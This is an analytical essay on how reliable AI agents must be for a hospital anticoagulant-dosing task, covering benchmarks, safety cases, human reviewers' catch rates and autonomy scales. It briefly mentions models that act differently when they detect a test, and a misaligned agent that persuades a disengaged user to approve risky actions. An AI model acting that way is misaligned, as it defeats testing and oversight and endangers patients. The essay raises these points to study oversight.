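The 3/*p* rule works only if the trials resemble real use and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Both conditions often fail in hospitals. Suppose the laboratory starts reporting a kidney test in different units, and the agent misreads the new numbers. Dozens of orders could go wrong in one morning, and no one could have predicted this from 30,000 error-free orders before the change.

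Repeated cases also make a trial look bigger than it is. If the 30,000 orders came from only 300 patients, and the agent's mistakes depended mostly on the patient, the hospital would have closer to 300 independent trials, enough to support a limit of one in 100. Past trials may also not reflect the system's reliability in use if the software has since been updated or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

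The reliability of long tasks also depends on whether errors are independent. If they are, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair mistakes will complete a 50-step task without an error in about 61% of runs (0.99⁵⁰). To do so in 99% of runs, it would have to make no more than about one error in 5,000 steps.

This calculation, often used to argue that agents can't do long tasks, is less solid than it looks. With the same 1% average error rate, the share of runs without errors could be anywhere from 50%, if no run has more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same few runs. An agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes can do better than any of these figures suggest. But an early misreading of a chart can spoil every later step, even if the agent then follows its plan perfectly.

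There is good evidence that agents' failures cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin flip, six attempts at a task would all have succeeded only one time in 64. A hospital that ran such an agent twice and compared the answers would miss many of its errors, because the agent would often be wrong both times.

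### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the human times at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. Neither measures how long an agent can work by itself.

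A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*.

Those two points are enough to draw the curve, but extending it can't settle the hospital's question. GPT-5's horizon would be about 29 seconds at 99% success and a tenth of a second at 99.99%, the ward's requirement. A pharmacist can't do anything useful in a tenth of a second, so the curve is meaningless at that level. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace because the 50% and 80% trends are close, but this is a guess, since it hasn't measured horizons at those rates.

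Agents have improved greatly since GPT-5. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The article doesn't give the success rate at that task length, which is a serious omission for anyone using the figure to decide what an agent can do unsupervised.

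Time horizons are uncertain even at a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that fixing one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a plausible systematic error in the human completion times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely changed the doubling time, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

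Equal jumps on the chart aren't equally hard either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### The same agents at work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Figures for real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own coding agents perform on research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but results varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

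Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to compare 80% horizons. Faisal reports Naam's results as about 9 minutes for real work at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam inferred those estimates from a general index of model capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But errors in that inference probably don't explain such a large gap, which we would expect if achieved reliability depends on the use as well as the model.

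Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, also tried six models on the organisation's own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead its capability index. Some of that shortfall may reflect a lack of skill rather than inconsistency.

### Measuring reliability directly

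Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately from capability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA's 165 general assistant tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files. The second was 26 simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, after the researchers dropped 24 that contained errors.

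They ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were. From the results they calculated twelve metrics, grouped under four headings:

- *Consistency* is how similar repeated runs are.
- *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when conditions change.
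- *Predictability* is how well an agent's confidence matches its success.
- *Safety* is how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm that does.

For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0. Five failures out of five also give 1, so an agent that orders the same wrong dose every time is perfectly consistent. That consistency makes its mistakes easier to find but no less harmful. Because consistency is only one part of reliability, a hospital would also have to count the wrong doses.

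Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

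Recent models did get better at judging how often they would be right overall, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which particular answers were wrong. A hospital agent would need that second skill to flag its own doubtful orders. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average score. They also recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act without human approval.

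The study is limited because it used only one software setup for each set of tasks and relied on another AI model to judge safety violations. It also predates the GPT-6 models and Claude Fable 5.2, so its finding of slow progress may not hold for the newest agents.

### What a benchmark can rule out

These tests are all far too small to demonstrate the failure rates in safety standards. If an agent got all 26 airline tasks right on all five runs, and the 130 runs were independent, the 3/*p* rule would put its failure rate below about 2.3%. But runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so counting only 26 trials is safer, which gives a limit of about 11%. Even a perfect score on METR's roughly 1,000 runs would only support a failure rate below 0.3%, and only for tasks like METR's.

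Benchmarks are much better at showing that an agent isn't reliable enough than at showing that it is. If an agent fails one task in five on a fair test of the work, evaluators don't need to run 30,000 trials to reject it for a job that allows one failure in 10,000. A good score only means that the agent is still a candidate, and the rest of the evidence has to come from other sources.

### Building a safety case

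Engineers often combine several kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with a claim about the whole system, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Chance and colleagues note, for instance, that the UL 4600 standard guides developers through writing safety cases for fully automated vehicles.

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that at most one in 100,000 rivaroxaban orders sent from the ward system has the wrong dose. Showing this by testing the agent alone would take 300,000 orders with no dosing errors. The hospital could instead add a small conventional program that calculates the permitted dose from the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and blocks any order that doesn't match.

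The safety case would then need two smaller claims. One is that the agent gets fewer than one dose in 1,000 wrong, which 3,000 orders in a row without an error would support. The other is that the checking program misses fewer than one wrong dose in 100, which the hospital could support by planting 300 errors and seeing the program block them all. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 100,000, from 3,300 trials instead of 300,000. Each claim has 95% confidence, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident that both are true.

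The saving also assumes that the program catches the agent's real mistakes as often as it catches planted ones. If a nurse types 95 kg instead of 59 kg into the chart, the agent may choose the wrong dose and the program may approve it, because both rely on the same weight. A good safety case would state this assumption and offer evidence for it, such as a count of how often weights in the charts are wrong. A reviewer could then challenge the weakest claim, which is hard to do with a single score.

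Someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than scientific assessment, in which an independent body checks that a system complies with regulations. Certification also applies only to the stated use, so the hospital would have to make the case again if it moved the agent to the children's ward, where doses depend much more on weight.

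## How human review changes the reliability a system needs

A pharmacist who reads the ward agent's orders does much the same job as the checking program. How much her review helps depends on her *catch rate*, the share of a system's failures that a human reviewer notices and corrects in time. The catch rate connects decision authority to required reliability because the pharmacist's role affects how many errors she can catch, which in turn affects how reliable the agent has to be.

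### The calculation

Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of its orders wrong and the pharmacist catches a share *c* of those. She misses the other 1 − *c*, so *p*(1 − *c*) of all orders reach a patient with the wrong dose. If the hospital will tolerate at most a share *r*, then *p*(1 − *c*) ≤ *r*, and therefore

*p* ≤ *r*/(1 − *c*)

For rivaroxaban, the hospital tolerates one wrong dose in 100,000.

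| Share of errors the pharmacist catches | Highest error rate the agent may have | Error-free testing needed at 500 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 6 days |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 60 days |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 | About 10 months |
| 0% (no reviewer) | 1 in 100,000 | About 20 months |

A pharmacist who catches 90% of errors would save the hospital about 18 months of testing, but only if the hospital knows she catches that many. It could test her by planting errors, as it did with the program. If she caught all of about 30 planted errors, the hospital could be 95% confident that she catches at least 90%.

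Small differences in the catch rate matter most when the rate is high. If it falls from 50% to 49%, the agent's permitted error rate drops only from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 51,000. If it falls from 99% to 98%, the pharmacist misses twice as many errors and the agent has to be twice as reliable.

Srivastava and Sah (2026) derive a more general version in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. The expected loss from a decision is the chance that the system fails, times the chance that a failure leads to harm at the chosen level of automation, times the average severity of that harm. If every wrong dose that gets past the pharmacist does harm, the middle term is 1 − *c*.

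The paper's main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. People halted the system only after the firm had nearly run out of capital, and a failure noticed that late doesn't count as caught.

Srivastava and Sah assume that the level of automation doesn't change how often the system fails, but admit this can be false, for instance if companies test their most automated systems more thoroughly. The ward calculation also assumes that the catch rate stays the same when the agent's error rate changes, a much shakier assumption.

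### Two quantities or one?

The formula may seem to undermine the distinction between authority and reliability. The argument would go like this:

1. The hospital can't work out how reliable the agent must be until it knows the catch rate.
2. The catch rate depends on who has authority. A pharmacist who must sign every order will probably catch more errors than one who has ten minutes to veto it, and nobody catches any if the agent acts alone.
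3. So the agent's required reliability depends on who has authority.
4. If the hospital can't determine one thing without knowing the other, they aren't really separate, and a single scale should record both.

The agent's authority affects its permitted error rate, *p*, but not the hospital's limit, *r*, which depends on what a wrong dose can do to a patient.

Authority also doesn't determine the catch rate. Suppose that, of the two pharmacists who work with the drafting version, the one who checks the chart catches 90% of errors and the one who relies on the agent's summary catches 50%. Both have the same authority on paper, but the second pharmacist's hospital needs an agent that makes one-fifth as many errors for the same number to get past review.

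The argument's main mistake is to assume that two things are the same because one depends on the other. A car's stopping distance depends on its speed, but it also depends on the brakes and the road, and we need separate terms for speed and distance to describe how one affects the other. Similarly, if a hospital recorded only "level 2", it couldn't work out how much more reliable the agent would have to be if the hospital's most careful pharmacist left.

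The objection is harder to answer if it concerns authority in practice rather than on paper. A reviewer who catches only 5% of errors has little influence over which doses patients get, and she may have stopped looking because the agent is so often right. Reliability and authority then affect each other, so the hospital can't settle one first and calculate the other from it. Bridge engineers face a similar problem because stronger beams are heavier and add to the load. They solve for both together, but they still need separate figures for strength and weight.

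Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, also distinguish the authority an organisation grants a person in advance from the person's actual influence on the outcome, which depends partly on chance and on the machine. They used information theory to measure that influence and applied the measure to autonomous weapons. The person's share was often low, even when the design assigned major functions to people.

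### Deferring to the machine

Many rules require a human reviewer without accounting for how many errors the reviewer will catch. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Most of the research he reviewed suggested that people couldn't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies called for. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

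One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees. Each student prescribed drugs for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one drug the student should have refused to prescribe. For some patients, the software gave a correct alert about that drug. For others, it gave no alerts, or it did not flag the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one.

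Without alerts, the students missed 49% of the dangerous drugs. With correct alerts they missed 8%, but when the software failed to warn them they missed 78%, more than with no alert system. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the software.

Experienced reviewers are better at catching a system's errors, but they still get many of these cases wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures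 were 82% and 46%. The gap between the two figures in each group overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because part of it comes from the help that correct suggestions gave.

The closest match to the ward is a trial with 30 American pharmacists. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports how they compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. Working alone, they rejected 81% of the wrong drugs. When an AI aid correctly flagged a wrong drug, they rejected 92%, or 96% if the aid also displayed its level of certainty. When the aid mistakenly approved a wrong drug, they rejected 77%, or 83% with the certainty display.

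The paper concludes that showing uncertainty protects against bad advice, but the evidence is weak because each pharmacist saw only two wrong drugs that the AI approved. With 15 pharmacists in each group, the difference between 77% and 83% is only two decisions (23 out of 30 versus 25 out of 30). The trial does suggest that automation bias can be mild when checking is easy, since the pharmacists had both pictures in front of them and caught most of the errors that the AI had approved.

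Checking a written answer against a patient's history is harder. In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed two-thirds of the faulty ones on average. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports more generally that people defer more to AI outputs that are harder to verify. Explanations from the AI don't reliably solve this and sometimes make people trust wrong answers more.

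### Attention when failures are rare

Reviewers also get tired and bored. This is clear in software development, where agents ask for permission so often that people have many chances to stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about.

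Testers caught the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But even if testers had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would have missed most of them.

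At a fixed limit of one uncaught failure in 100,000, these catch rates would lead to very different requirements for the machine.

| Reviewers | Study | Share of failures caught | Highest error rate the machine may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists, after an AI without a certainty display approved the wrong drug | Lester and colleagues | 77% | 1 in 23,000 |
| Very experienced radiologists, given a wrong suggestion | *Augmentation or erosion?* | 46% | 1 in 55,000 |
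| Physicians checking drafted replies | PcMED Project | About 33% | 1 in 67,000 |
| Medical students whose software gave no warning | Lyell and colleagues | 22% | 1 in 78,000 |
| Software testers, whole study | Anthropic | 14% | 1 in 86,000 |
| Software testers after 50 or more requests | Anthropic | 5% | 1 in 95,000 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the professions. But everyone in the table had the power to reject the machine's output, and the required reliability still varies by a factor of four. For the tired software testers, it is almost as high as it would be with no reviewer.

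Even these figures may be too optimistic for the ward, because most of the experiments had much higher failure rates than a hospital would accept. Almost a third of the later suggestions given to the radiologists were wrong. If a pharmacist checks 100 orders a shift, five shifts a week, and the agent gets one dose in 10,000 wrong, she would come across a mistake about once every five months. None of these studies measured how well people catch errors that rare.

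*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) models a person's trust as changing with each piece of advice, partly according to whether the last piece was right. The more a person trusts the machine, the more likely they are to comply. A better agent can therefore lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, much as 999 correct stops make the driver less attentive in Koopman's example.

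Suppose the ward's agent gets one dose in 1,000 wrong and the pharmacist catches 90% of the errors, so one order in 10,000 reaches a patient with the wrong dose. The supplier then installs a model that makes one error in 5,000. A mistake now reaches the pharmacist every ten days instead of every two, so she reads less carefully and catches 50%. Patients are no safer, because one order in 10,000 still reaches them with the wrong dose. If her catch rate dropped to 20%, one order in 6,250 would, and patients would be worse off than with the old model.

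This effect is limited because the pharmacist can miss at most all of the errors. She used to miss one in ten, so an agent more than ten times as reliable as the first would leave patients safer even if she stopped reading. The risk comes when the agent is reliable enough that she pays less attention but not reliable enough to work without her. A drop in attention also does the most damage where review used to be excellent. The software testers' miss rate rose only from about 83% to 95% during a session, whereas a reviewer who slips from catching 99% of errors to 95% lets through five times as many.

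### What users do in practice

Outside experiments, people gradually stop approving each step. In Anthropic's February study of how customers use its agents, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.)

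Anthropic reads this as a change of method, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections. But we can't work out what share of errors users catch from the interruptions alone, because nobody counted the errors users missed. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, in which case they could interrupt more often and still miss a larger share of its errors. And 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with errors.

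An agent could make up for some of this by asking for help when it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5–5.2%. Users more often corrected the agent after it had finished than interrupted it. A later correction is good enough for code that nobody has run yet, but it comes too late for a dose that a patient has already swallowed.

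### Mistakes the reviewer can't see

A careful reviewer may still miss an error if she relies on the same information as the machine, just as the checking program does when a nurse mistypes a patient's weight. Suppose 20% of the agent's errors come from wrong data in the chart, and the pharmacist has no other way to learn the patient's weight or kidney function. If she catches none of these errors and 95% of the others, her overall catch rate is 76%, and the agent may make at most one error in 24,000 orders. A hospital that had tested her only on the other errors would have measured 95% and allowed one in 5,000. Even if she caught all of the other errors, her overall catch rate would be only 80%.

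A second pharmacist reading the same chart wouldn't help with these errors, but a nurse who weighed the patient would. Douer and Meyer make the related point that if someone who gets all their information through an automated system follows its advice and causes harm, it is unclear how much of the outcome they are responsible for.

The agent may also make errors harder to see. Omissions are a common example, because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing from a summary that otherwise reads well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the more worrying possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose goals conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. The rate at which reviewers catch unintentional errors would be a poor guide to how often they would catch this kind of failure.

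### When the reviewer makes things worse

The formula assumes that the pharmacist only ever removes errors, but she could also change a correct dose to a wrong one. If she does this to a share *e* of the correct orders, the hospital's condition becomes

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*e* ≤ *r*

A pharmacist who spoils one correct order in 50,000 exceeds a limit of one in 100,000, even if the agent never makes a mistake. This is a good reason to let her stop an order but require a second check before she changes the dose. Stopping correct orders also causes delays. Lester's pharmacists, working alone, rejected 5.4% of the correct drugs, a rate that would hold up 27 correct orders a day on this ward.

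There is plenty of evidence that people can make a machine's performance worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People with AI performed better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

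It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
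| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People cut the AI's error rate from 27% to 10% on the bird task, which is equivalent to catching 63% of its errors and adding none. On the hotel reviews, they raised it from 27% to 31%, adding more errors than they caught. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The overall pattern has held since the arrival of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*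 describes one medical example, a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Doctors who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

These results are strong evidence that a person doesn't always add safety, but weaker evidence against review, because they mostly measure average performance. A pharmacist who makes routine doses slightly worse could lower the average score but still save lives by stopping the rare tenfold overdose.

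### When review works

Human review can also remove most of a machine's errors. In research summarised by *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes, it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The conditions were favourable, because errors were so common that reviewers had every reason to look for them, and many were garbled words that are easy to spot. Review also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note.

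Professionals don't always defer to algorithms. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a more recent randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were simply adopting a chatbot's assessments. The researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from the notes of those who didn't. That is encouraging, though it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

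What people review also seems to matter. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Plans may be easier to disagree with, since a reviewer can object to preferences as well as mistakes. But plans also come up less often than permission requests, and they give the reviewer enough context to judge what the agent is trying to do. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

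A hospital can't learn what share of errors its reviewers catch by counting the changes they make. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 15% of AI-drafted notes untouched, and the average share of words they changed ranged from 2% for one physician to 69% for another. The physician who changed 2% might have been careless or might have had excellent drafts. Approval records can at least expose the worst cases of careless review. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose rejecting a bank's claim about how much autonomy an agent has if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance".

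Green wanted government agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The hospital would get the most direct evidence for the ward by planting wrong orders among the real ones, with a safeguard to stop any that the pharmacist approves. The planted orders would have to include errors that are hard to see, such as a plausible dose based on a wrong weight. The hospital would also have to keep planting them, because a pharmacist who sees a wrong order every week will probably stay more alert than one who sees two a year.

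## Autonomy scales for AI agents

Once a hospital knows how many errors its pharmacist catches, it can decide how much freedom to give the agent. It needs to record that decision, and might use one of the several autonomy scales that researchers have proposed. But "autonomy" is ambiguous, because a level on such a scale could show who decides, what the system can do or how often it must be right.

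Lassiter and Bent, who surveyed ways of evaluating AI agents, found that researchers measure autonomy by how well the agent performs tasks, by the agent's role or by the user's role. They list reliability, meaning consistent performance over time and across repeated runs, as a separate metric.

### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a framework for grading AI systems on performance and generality. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. From Level 2 up, the researchers compare a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill.

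| Level | Performance | Example on a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

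To be rated at a given level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT at Level 1 because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

A percentile doesn't determine an error rate. Suppose the best 1% of pharmacists get one rivaroxaban dose in 5,000 wrong, and a hospital allows an agent working alone to get one in 100,000 wrong. An agent that matched those pharmacists would be rated Exceptional but would make 20 times as many errors as the hospital allows. For docusate, an agent rated only Competent might be good enough. Morris and colleagues treat reliability as part of performance, and argue that a model that can do mathematics but "is not reliably correct" doesn't yet perform well enough. But they also rated the image generator DALL·E 2 as Expert even though it drew hands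 with the wrong number of fingers.

They grade autonomy separately from capability, from 0 (no AI) through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to 5 (a fully autonomous agent). They argue that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't determine which level people choose. Full autonomy, for example, is likely to work only with an Exceptional AGI or better. But even when fully self-driving cars are common, a driving school will still want cars that learners can drive. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, also treats the autonomy levels as a separate dimension. Later work has mainly developed the capability side. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), for example, lists the cognitive abilities an AGI should match.

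The autonomy levels are rather vague about authority. At Level 4, the AI "drives interaction" while a person gives guidance and feedback or does some subtasks. Both the drafting and veto versions of the ward agent could fit that description, so the level doesn't determine whether an order needs a signature.

Level 5 also depends partly on how well the system behaves, not just on what it is permitted to do. Morris and colleagues write that their definition implicitly requires the AI to act in an "aligned" way, roughly as people intend, without continuous oversight, and to know when to consult people. A hospital could let an agent act alone, but if the agent never asked for help when it needed it, it arguably wouldn't be at Level 5. The definition doesn't include a failure rate.

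### Driving levels adapted to agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE driving levels to AI agents in general. Each level describes both the system and its *principal*, the person or group it works for.

| Level | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | Only what the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1: restricted | A single task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
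| A.2: partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| A.3: intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4: high | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the system outside those circumstances |
| A.5: full | All tasks | Nothing |

The two columns can suggest different levels for the same agent. If the hospital keeps a superb agent drafting indefinitely, the agent may be able to do every task, which suggests A.4 or A.5. But a pharmacist still makes the critical decision on every order, which suggests A.3 or lower. Lassiter and Bent classify this scale as measuring task performance, but that describes only one of the two columns.

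Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's *efficacy* separately from its autonomy, on a scale from E.0 to E.5, according to how much it can change its environment and how consequential that environment is. Efficacy is closer to severity than autonomy is. They put the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools at the same autonomy level, A.3. But AlphaGo is only at E.1 because it can't affect anything outside the game, while Claude is at E.3. A Waymo self-driving car is at A.4 and E.4.

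However, the human role also affects efficacy. The framework distinguishes physical environments, where an agent acts directly, from "mediated" ones, where it can affect the world only through people. An agent with intermediate impact is at E.3 in a mediated environment and E.4 in a physical one. If the hospital let its agent set an infusion pump directly instead of advising a nurse, the agent's autonomy and efficacy could both rise, so adding the two scores would count part of the change twice.

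Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend stronger oversight as autonomy rises, from periodic review at A.1 to possible continuous monitoring at A.4, with a way to override the agent. They use efficacy to determine which safety measures an agent needs. Neither scale includes a required error rate.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has the clearest account of autonomy as a role. Its five levels describe what the user does.

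| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request | Make the plans and invoke or approve each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work | Give advice and ask for changes |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or needs approval | Approve actions and supply things like passwords |
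| L5 | Observer | Does everything | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate the levels with an agent that is asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level. At L1, the user looks for studies and asks the agent to summarise them. At L2, the user and the agent divide the work. At L3, the agent proposes a plan and revises it after the user comments. At L4, the agent mostly asks for passwords and for approval of a report format it has already chosen, and at L5 it simply delivers the report.

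The level can't measure the model's abilities, since they don't change in this example. A developer can make a capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one work alone on simple tasks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think L1 suits work where mistakes have serious consequences and L4 suits large numbers of low-stakes decisions. This is advice about choosing a level, and the stakes aren't part of how the level is defined.

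The scale still leaves some doubt about who decides. The drafting version of the ward agent is at L4, because the agent does all the work and then waits for a signature. But users at L4 can choose which actions need approval, so an agent that asks only for passwords could also be at L4. The veto version doesn't fit any level well. A pharmacist can stop a single order, which gives her more control than the off-switch at L5, but the agent doesn't need her approval as it would at L4.

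*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, records the autonomy level as well as which actions need approval, whether one approval covers all later actions, and whether the user can withdraw that approval.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a newer scale with a boundary where the hospital needs one, between levels A2 and A3. At A2, an agent takes consequential actions only after a person approves them or it gets equivalent outside confirmation. At A3, it can take them alone within set limits. The drafting version would be at A2 and the solo version at A3. The veto version would probably also be at A3, because a pharmacist who says nothing hasn't approved the order.

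### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit the agent with an *autonomy case*, which resembles a safety case but argues that the agent behaves at a certain level "and no higher". The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

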